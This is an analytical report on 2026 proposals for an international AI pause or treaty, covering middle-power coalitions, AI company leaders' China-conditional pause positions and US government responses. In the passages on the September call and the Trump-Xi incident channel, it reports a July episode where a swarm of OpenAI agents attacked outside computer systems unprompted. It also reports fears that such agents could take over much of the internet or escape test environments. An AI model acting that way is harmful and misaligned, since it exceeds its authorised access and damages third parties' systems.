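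Some middle powers have reasons to avoid signing first. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a study of South Korea, Singapore and India, finds that they gain influence by delaying, by siding with different powers on different questions, and by helping rival systems of rules converge ("normative intermediation"). A government that wants both Washington and Beijing to accept it as a go-between may lose that position if it joins one camp's treaty early. Singapore did sign the September call, but the call commits it to very little.

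The great powers could also ignore the finished treaty. Scher and colleagues would let states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development" join their American and Chinese council later. Under that plan, a country would get a seat because it had something the leaders need, such as a chip factory, and signing an earlier treaty would do little to help.

### A treaty that starts at 20 per cent

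The most detailed plan for using such leverage is a middle-power agreement by Amadori and co-authors, a sequel to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. It is meant to accompany verified limits, such as those in Articles IV to IX of MIRI's agreement, and to press other states to accept them. Unlike Scher and colleagues, Amadori and co-authors do not assume that either superpower cooperates at the start.

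Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of their AI services. They would also agree in advance on red lines for AI research, each with its own penalty. As a non-member moved on to more dangerous research, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, so that the offender could not single out one of them for retaliation. In extreme cases the agreement would treat dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and recognise a right of self-defence, which raises the same legal problem as MIRI's protective actions.

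The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and at least 20 per cent of its population. Unlike a clause naming the United States and China, this membership trigger is meant to protect early members from confronting a superpower while the coalition is too small to matter. Once the coalition reaches the threshold, its members must act whether or not the superpowers have joined.

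Rough 2025 figures, at market exchange rates, show which groups would be large enough.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Enough to start the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 countries behind the September call | 15% | 6% | No |
| Those 20 and India | 19% | 24% | No |
| Those 20, India and Japan | 23% | 25% | Yes |
| The European Union and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |
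| The United States and China | 43% | 21% | Yes |

No country can block the agreement alone, since it would need more than 80 per cent of the world's GDP or population. Even if the United States and China both refused, the rest of the world would have more than enough of each. But a coalition of rich countries would find the population threshold much harder to meet than the GDP threshold. Without India, they would need several of the largest developing countries, which may care more about gaining access to AI than about restricting it. India's share of GDP is more than twice as large when adjusted for local prices, so the group in the second row might qualify under that measure.

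Neither threshold measures leverage over AI. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea together have about 3 per cent of the world's GDP and 1 per cent of its people, but they hold the main chokepoints in the chip supply chain. A coalition could meet both thresholds without any of them and have little to withhold except access to its markets. Negotiators could fix this by adding a third condition, such as requiring members to produce a certain share of the world's chipmaking equipment, which would give the Netherlands a veto.

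Amadori and co-authors hope that membership becomes more attractive as the coalition grows, until each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining. They admit that this depends on timing. Leaders who think superintelligence is a few years away may accept enormous economic losses for a chance of total victory, and embargoes would then only slow them. One of the writers has conceded that the first version did not deal with American pressure on individual members, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. Such penalties might hold a coalition together but would also make governments more reluctant to join.

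In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) of ControlAI wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then build an agreement with other countries. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders who tried to develop it. The essay doesn't say how many members the agreement would need to begin, unlike the 2023 treaty Miotti drafted, which any two states could start. The American ban would not wait for China.

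### Promises that wait for Washington and Beijing

A middle power could instead ratify limits that take effect only once both the United States and China have ratified them. Until then, the country would not provoke anyone or have to give anything up.

Such a promise could still be useful to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect a deal between them alone to last only a couple of years. If France, Canada and Britain had already ratified limits that would begin on the same day, the deal could last longer, and American and Chinese negotiators would have one less reason to hesitate. The promise would be most useful from countries that could otherwise host companies trying to escape the limits. The United Arab Emirates is building data centres with American partners, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

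*The Closing Window* (2026) gives a reason to collect these promises early. If AI development spreads to more countries, any later agreement will have to satisfy more of them. If states also become less clearly aligned with either superpower, the United States and China will no longer be able to bring their allies into an agreement. While a government has no frontier AI companies, it can promise restraint without a domestic industry lobbying against the promise.

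No government is known to have signed an AI limit that takes effect only when rival states join, whether those rivals are the United States and China or others.

### Why middle powers hesitate

Smaller countries' leverage over AI supplies may not last. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme by cutting off supplies, but only for the few years it would take to build a domestic supply chain. Threatening to do so might also lead the superpower to start building one sooner. The Netherlands does not fully control its strongest source of leverage, chipmaking equipment, because the United States already has a say over what it can sell. American rules cover some equipment made abroad with American technology, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes.

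The United States can also cut off access to AI itself. Brookings reports that in June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A hospital or bank in Canada that relied on either model would have lost access with no say in the matter. Some governments will take this as a reason not to annoy the United States, and others as a reason to depend on it less. The Carnegie Endowment warns that both superpowers may try to block activism by middle powers.

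Governments that want to depend less on US and Chinese AI tend to build their own AI industry rather than pursue a treaty. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in its own interests. In October, Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the European Union to adopt a "Middle Power Charter". *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) describes the charter as concerning independence and cooperation on technology. The charter contains no plan to limit AI training. A country can pursue sovereign AI without frontier models, since smaller models can do a great deal. But each country that does build a frontier company is another state whose demands a later treaty must meet.

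Other governments have made deals with the United States. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and investment in data centres. Forethought, a research group, recommends a similar deal for Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It thinks the United States needs their help to beat China, so they should offer that help in exchange for protection and a share of the benefits. This uses the same leverage as the Amadori plan for the opposite purpose. The Netherlands cannot offer its machines to help the United States win the race while also threatening to withhold them unless the race stops.

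Many officials may also not think the matter is urgent. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers underestimate how fast AI is progressing and how far its effects will reach, and so lack the political motive to coordinate. A government that expects AI to be about as important as the smartphone will not risk a trade war over it. The September call suggests that this is changing among heads of government, at least in what they are willing to say.

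### What governments had signed by December 2026

On 9 November, France launched the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* ("Some countries and technology companies signed a declaration on AI safety") lists the first signatories as ten companies and six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway). The call remained open to others. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits one of the companies, Japan's Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

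Signatories of the Paris Call promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and to set up rapid alerts for serious incidents. In the commitment closest to a pause, developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". But the text sets no common limit on risk and no level of danger at which anyone must use these mechanisms. Companies agree to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French group CeSIA that the call lacks teeth.

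Shared evaluation methods would still be useful to a later treaty with a risk trigger, because institutes that already measure danger the same way are less likely to disagree about whether a model has crossed the treaty's threshold. If the Paris signatories publish comparable results, they will have started some of the work that Scholefield and colleagues' treaty leaves to its safety institutes. They will have done so without the American and Chinese governments, although two leading American developers have signed.

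Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called more broadly for member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that states needed common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

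Guterres did not propose a halt or a condition on who must join. The deadline is in November 2027, almost eleven months after he leaves office, so a successor would have to hold governments to it. The summit also showed what smaller and poorer countries want in return for their support. Its closing statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, calls for more investment in AI in the Global South, and participants proposed that regions share pools of AI chips. A treaty that offered these pools, subject to inspection, would give these countries a reason to join early and give inspectors a place to practise.

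#### Bills and letters in Parliament

British legislators have gone further than their government. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). They also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement and build "a coalition of the willing". They treated this agreement as separate from the British ban, which would not depend on it.

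The government said it did not support the bill, and a backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without government help. When a Conservative peer asked what discussions ministers were having about international rules for superintelligence, the answer described how Britain's AI Security Institute shares information with its counterparts but did not mention a treaty (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Welsh MP Ben Lake planned to press for domestic restrictions and an international agreement in a Commons debate on 26 October (Mansfield, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, 2026).

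In June, Miotti counted more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who had called for binding limits on AI, up to a ban. They spoke as individuals, and neither parliament has adopted their position.

### Did the nuclear ban treaty change anyone's conduct?

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the nearest precedent for a ban written by countries that do not have the technology. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it. More than 70 states have now joined, none of them in NATO. A nuclear-armed state may join first and then destroy its weapons on an agreed schedule, but none has joined.

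The nuclear-armed states have not behaved as if the treaty constrained them. In March 2021, two months after it took effect, Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, although it had planned to lower it to 180. China's stockpile grew from about 350 warheads that year to about 600 by early 2025, by outside estimates. The world total has fallen since 2021, mainly because the United States and Russia are still dismantling old warheads, as they were long before the treaty.

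The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also changed little for its members, because nearly all of them had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and were keeping that promise. An AI treaty among countries with no frontier developers would have the same weakness.

The treaty's supporters mainly hoped to make nuclear weapons less acceptable, and there is some evidence that they did. ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, which includes the United States, Russia and China, called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Campaigners see the influence of the ban treaty's members, who had condemned all nuclear threats five months earlier, but Russia's threats over Ukraine are at least as good an explanation.

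In 2020 the United States took the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons seriously enough to urge governments that had ratified it to withdraw, though none did. Sweden had voted for the text in 2017, but the American defence secretary reportedly warned that signing would harm military cooperation, and in 2019 Sweden decided not to sign. Sweden's choice is a bad sign for an AI coalition, which would need countries with close ties to Washington and something to lose.

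The comparison is less discouraging for a coalition with economic leverage. Members of the nuclear ban treaty supply almost nothing that a nuclear-armed state needs for its weapons. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, however, could stop new chip factories from opening. Of those three, the Netherlands signed both the September call and the Paris Call, Japan signed only the Paris Call, and South Korea was not on either list of signatories when the lists were published.

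## AI company leaders who support a pause only if China takes part

The companies that build frontier AI could slow it down without waiting for a treaty. In 2026 several of their leaders said they wanted to, but most set conditions on who else must slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set the clearest condition on 6 December, when he said the American industry should pause only as part of a global pause that includes China.

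### Earlier conditional promises

In September 2025, protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. One of the London strikers, Michaël Trazzi, asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop building frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to stop. Hassabis did not do so at the time, but in January 2026, when an interviewer in Davos asked whether he would favour a pause if every other company and country paused, he said he thought so.

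Other companies were making their safety promises depend on rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models, whatever anyone else did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could be less safe if a careful company stopped alone. In an essay that January, Amodei had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going.

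### From an option to pause to a request for tools

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. But Anthropic also said a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree, a condition quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

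On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a pause or promise to do anything themselves. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter. Willison later put the number of signatures at 1,324.

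Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement from OpenAI that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to slow it. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

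### The September call and its supporters

By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was willing to see companies slow down before any agreement existed. In a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he said that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he asked governments to make international coordination a top priority.

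Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for changing position. The first was that AI had started to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

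The essay distinguishes between steps one company can take alone and steps that require its rivals to take part. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever other companies did. Limits on the pace of progress would require all the leading companies in democratic countries to take part, and some of these limits would need government help because competition law restricts such agreements. Amodei preferred checkpoints based on a model's abilities. For example, a model that could escape the isolated systems in which companies usually test AI would need certified safety properties before release, according to Parekh's (2026) summary in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

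Amodei saw four possible agreements with China. He considered a ban on using AI to make biological weapons the most feasible. Testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, though he thought a limit modeled on the SALT missile treaties might just be possible. He thought a full pause was unlikely any time soon.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed that AI should slow down, Parekh reports, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already disagreed. President Trump also pushed back, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too, and said the company did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety.

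By early December, these leaders' positions were as follows. A dash means that no specific commitment is known.

| | Would do alone | Would do with US rivals, or under a US law | Would do only with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Admit evaluators, wait 14 days before using new models to improve AI, delay one large training run | Common safety standards, checkpoints, a wait of 60 to 90 days | A treaty limit on recursive self-improvement, a full pause |
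| Altman | Admit evaluators, continue safety work | Follow federal safety standards | — |
| Hassabis | — | Supports a slowdown | A pause, if every company and country joins |
| Musk | — | Supports a slowdown | — |

Many more AI company leaders support a slowdown than support any particular limit. Only Amodei has said in any detail which steps depend on whose participation.

### How Amodei can oppose a pause and accept one

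On 30 November, in *Part 2*, Amodei called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Six days later, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he wrote on X that China was very unlikely to join a global pause, "but we should try". The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes his description of the pause as a "truly global, verifiable pause" and reports that Beijing has responded.

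The two statements are compatible if the pause is short. Amodei had given three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. If China verifiably stops too, the first reason no longer applies. The benefits would arrive later, but Amodei believes researchers could use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk. The third reason then becomes an argument for giving companies time to make AI safe. In the earlier example, Amodei would rank mutual restraint above an open race, and an open race above holding back alone. A halt lasting decades, which MIRI thinks may be necessary, would be much harder to reconcile with his view of the benefits.

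Whether a pause that includes China is "infeasible" depends on the odds. If China had a 3 per cent chance of joining and a pause would last 18 months (both invented figures), trying for one would gain about 16 days of pause on average. That is worth a diplomatic effort, but plans shouldn't depend on a pause, and Amodei's don't. He thinks it more realistic that democracies will adopt security and export controls that hold China back, while China limits its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he also doubts an agreement to pause would last.

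In *Part 2* Amodei makes one exception to the China condition, saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This risk trigger does not depend on what anyone else does, but Anthropic alone decides when it applies. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument against stopping alone, because Chinese companies could carry on with the same unsafe technology.

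### Is the China condition an excuse?

A company's promise to pause only if China does can be empty, like a state's signature, if its leaders are confident that China will refuse. Critics suspect the condition is popular for this reason. A post on the AI Impacts blog argues that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI is extremely dangerous and could surely arrange a mutual pause if they wanted one. It asks what is stopping them from approaching China's leader. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) records a similar complaint that, in the July letter, the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

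The companies' financial interests make the suspicion reasonable. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, which it did in November. Karpf's objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because someone in that position should not set the pace for everyone. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the technology analyst Rob Enderle dismissed Anthropic's June post as strategic marketing, but also thought that rival countries would ignore any pause that lacked strict verification.

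The usual defence of the condition, and Enderle's second point, is that if the United States stops and China doesn't, the danger will still arrive and China will be ahead when it does. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It isn't clear, for example, how a small advantage in models would become military domination.

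How far the defence holds depends on the length of the pause. Suppose American labs would build a dangerous model in T months, and Chinese labs L months after that. If only the Americans pause, for p months, the first dangerous model arrives after T + min(p, L) months. With a six-month lead, a two-month pause delays the danger by two months and leaves the United States ahead. A twelve-month pause delays it by only six months, and China builds the model first. A pause by the leading side alone therefore delays the danger by at most the length of its lead, and extending the pause beyond that only changes who is ahead. The delay could be longer if Chinese labs depend on copying American models.

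This argument also explains the condition about American rivals. If Anthropic stops alone, L is the gap between it and the next company, which may be only weeks. If all the American labs stop together, L is the gap between them and China. *America First*, a Substack essay, starts from the claim that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and discusses whether the country could slow down alone.

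Amodei accepts much of this. According to Parekh's summary of the September essay, the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down, which implies that they can slow down somewhat without China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. There is also a defensible reason to save some of the lead for later. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. If later models are even more informative, the same two months may be more useful next year. But a company can make that argument every year, so it should say when it expects to use the time.

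### What a sincere company would do

The China condition excuses a company only from pausing for longer than the American lead, so the company can be judged by how much it does within that lead. Anthropic has taken small steps. For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. It has also delayed a large training run by about six weeks. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if kept up as AI takes over AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and that the training delay adds only two or three days. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would add about two months, well short of most estimates of the American lead.

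Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading *Part 2*, he changed the 50 to 85. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have found the wait costly. Still, Anthropic adopted the wait without requiring rivals to do the same, and calls it an experiment and a first small step. Extending it to 60 days, or agreeing a joint wait with OpenAI and Google, would be much better evidence of sincerity and would not need China's consent.

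A sincere company would also say exactly what would satisfy its condition. "If China joins" could mean a signature, a law or a successful inspection of Chinese data centres, and a company that has not said which it means could always ask for more. A sincere company could publish a clause saying that it will stop training above a stated limit within 30 days after the United States and China accept the same limit and inspectors confirm that both have stopped. No AI company is known to have published such a clause.

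A company that wanted a pause would also work to make the condition achievable. Amodei wants a pause to be verifiable, and some of the tools for that are years away, so the company would fund research on them and offer its own data centres for trials. Embedded evaluators are a real step in this direction because they could confirm that a lab had stopped, although Chinese officials would need a reason to trust them. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* criticises Amodei's earlier international plan for being limited to one group of democracies. It suggests a UN process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability.

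Export controls are the hardest issue for Anthropic's position on a pause. Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, which lengthens the American lead and so leaves more room to slow down. But the controls also lead Chinese officials to see safety talks as a form of containment, which makes the pause he says he would accept less likely. He could address that suspicion by saying which controls he would lift, and in what order, if China paused and let inspectors in. If he would keep all of them even then, China would have little reason to join, and Anthropic could hardly blame Beijing alone for the lack of a pause.

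## How the US government has responded, 2023–2026

A treaty that takes effect only when rival states join would need both China and the United States, and no US administration has offered to limit frontier AI even if China does the same. From 2023 to 2025, officials who opposed a pause often said that China would not stop. A treaty that binds the United States only once China joins addresses that objection. Since September 2026, President Trump has opposed a pause on the grounds that the United States is ahead and wants to stay ahead, which would still apply if China accepted every limit in a treaty.

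### Talks with China under Biden

President Biden's administration never supported the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for in March 2023. When reporters asked Biden in early April whether AI was dangerous, he said it could be, and that companies should make sure their products were safe before releasing them. In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. An executive order in October required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the results of their safety tests, but it let them continue the runs they reported. The reporting threshold was a hundred times the level at which MIRI's drafts would ban training.

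The Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, opposed the six-month pause in May 2023 because America's adversaries would not observe it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted strict rules for AI, told a hearing with Sam Altman of OpenAI that month that he worried about a complete stop because the rest of the world would not wait. Neither man said what the United States should do if its adversaries agreed to stop too.

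The Biden administration was willing to discuss AI with other governments, including China's. In November 2023 the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promised further cooperation, but set no limits. Two weeks later Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Camp and Bachman (2025) call the results modest in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories. They consider the most significant result to be Biden and Xi's November 2024 understanding that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

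A year of diplomacy produced a one-sentence understanding on a subject where the two countries already agreed. It included no inspections and did not slow either country's AI companies. Biden's officials also wanted to keep China behind. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, and the first broad export controls followed three weeks later.

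### Vance, the Action Plan and the United Nations

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on taking office in January 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." According to Camp and Bachman, Vance also warned that excessive regulation could paralyse AI development and would hurt leading countries such as the United States most. China signed the summit's closing statement, but the American and British governments declined to.

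Vance was less sure in May, when Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that part of the problem was that China might not pause as well, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. A treaty that starts only when China joins is designed to remove the fear of getting the 0 in the earlier example, which is the fear Vance described.

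The administration published *America's AI Action Plan* that July. In the foreword, Trump set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also called for research on how models work and how to control them, and for CAISI to test frontier models for threats to national security. It proposed location checks on chips to keep them out of China. Treaty inspectors would want much the same technology. The administration complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards on surveillance, and it wanted American diplomats to resist both.

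In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI". The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons, so he evidently did not object to verification as such.

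The agency in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could set limits by majority vote even if the United States disagreed, which is what Kratsios rejected. The council proposed by Scher and colleagues could not act without American consent, so an administration that took only Kratsios's position could sign a treaty creating it without contradicting itself.

### Trump's refusal on 13 September

The day after Amodei published his call for a slowdown, reporters asked Trump about it. Trump said "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who he said were raising things that would not happen, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins".

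House Speaker Mike Johnson was more open to rules. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", and he wanted industry leaders to work them out together at a single meeting. But he also said that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security.

Over the next two days Trump hardened his position. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that he described the call for a slowdown as a plot that would benefit Beijing. In a phone call broadcast at a conference with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Trump called the danger a hoax and said that robots would not take over the world. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

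A president can act within days, while a statute or treaty takes years and may be out of date by the time it takes effect. In June 2026 the administration used export-control law to force two Anthropic models offline because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity guardrails. Garekar notes that it had to use that law because the United States has no law specific to AI safety. Trump had signed an order that same month letting companies decide whether the government would review their new models. Such discretion may protect Americans from a particular model, but a foreign government can't rely on it, because the next decision could go the other way.

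### The September summit

Xi visited Washington for three days later that month. American lawmakers and AI experts had hoped for a breakthrough on AI, but Trump said afterwards, "We didn't spend that much time talking about it."

The White House announced in a fact sheet late on 25 September that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They would also open a channel for handling AI incidents, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on before the summit. Despite the name, the talks are about AI in general. The two sides have not said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other.

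China's foreign ministry also announced the channel and the November dialogue. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes a Chinese analyst, Wang Zichen, who thought the working-level contacts showed an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable.

An incident channel would be useful in a crisis like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems. If a similar swarm of agents spread from an American data centre to Chinese networks, American officials could use the channel to explain that it was not a deliberate attack. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, secure channels come in the second of six stages, and the training ban in the fourth. But countries can also run a hotline for years without agreeing to limits. Washington and Moscow opened theirs in 1963, nine years before their first agreement to limit long-range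 nuclear weapons.

On 26 September, the day after the fact sheet, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared fears of AI to fears of global warming, which he has also called a hoax. He also opposed combining efforts with China. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

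These are two separate refusals. The second is a good reason to avoid a joint laboratory, since the country with the better technology would give away more. It is a weaker reason to refuse a halt, because two countries can stop training without showing each other their models. Inspectors would still learn something about each side's data centres, but researchers are developing inspection methods that reveal as little as possible. The first refusal covers any slowdown, with or without China.

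### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with leaders from six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that each company promised "robust internal controls", an independent auditor to check whether the controls were working, and a board committee to review the auditors' findings. The companies also agreed on protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

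Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a board of about ten people to oversee it. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Some of the companies were already taking these steps or had promised to.

The accord contains no condition about China, and none of its terms would need one. It requires no company to slow down and sets no level of danger at which training must stop. The auditors would check a company's own controls, so a company with undemanding controls could pass. But if the United States ever agreed to a halt, an auditor who had already spent a year inside a laboratory could more easily confirm that training had stopped.

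Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California (USC), thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, also at USC, was sceptical of relying so much on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that lead companies to take risks.

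Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump described AI as a contest between the United States and China with no second place. He saw no reason to cooperate much with China while the United States was ahead, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?"

### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent considered an agreement on military AI one of the trip's major achievements. Both sides accepted that neither should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

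This extends the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to other large operations. It is also vaguer, because a human who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute is involved in some sense. An inspector could not easily tell from outside whether a person or a program had made a decision.

Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He said American laboratories still had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. The administration seems willing to accept commitments that preserve that lead, so it might also agree to exchange incident reports or warn China before a risky experiment, but not to cap training.

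BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but Bessent's account mentions no guardrails beyond military use. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's official account reports that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific mechanism. The guardrails were probably either the military agreement itself or a general statement of intent.

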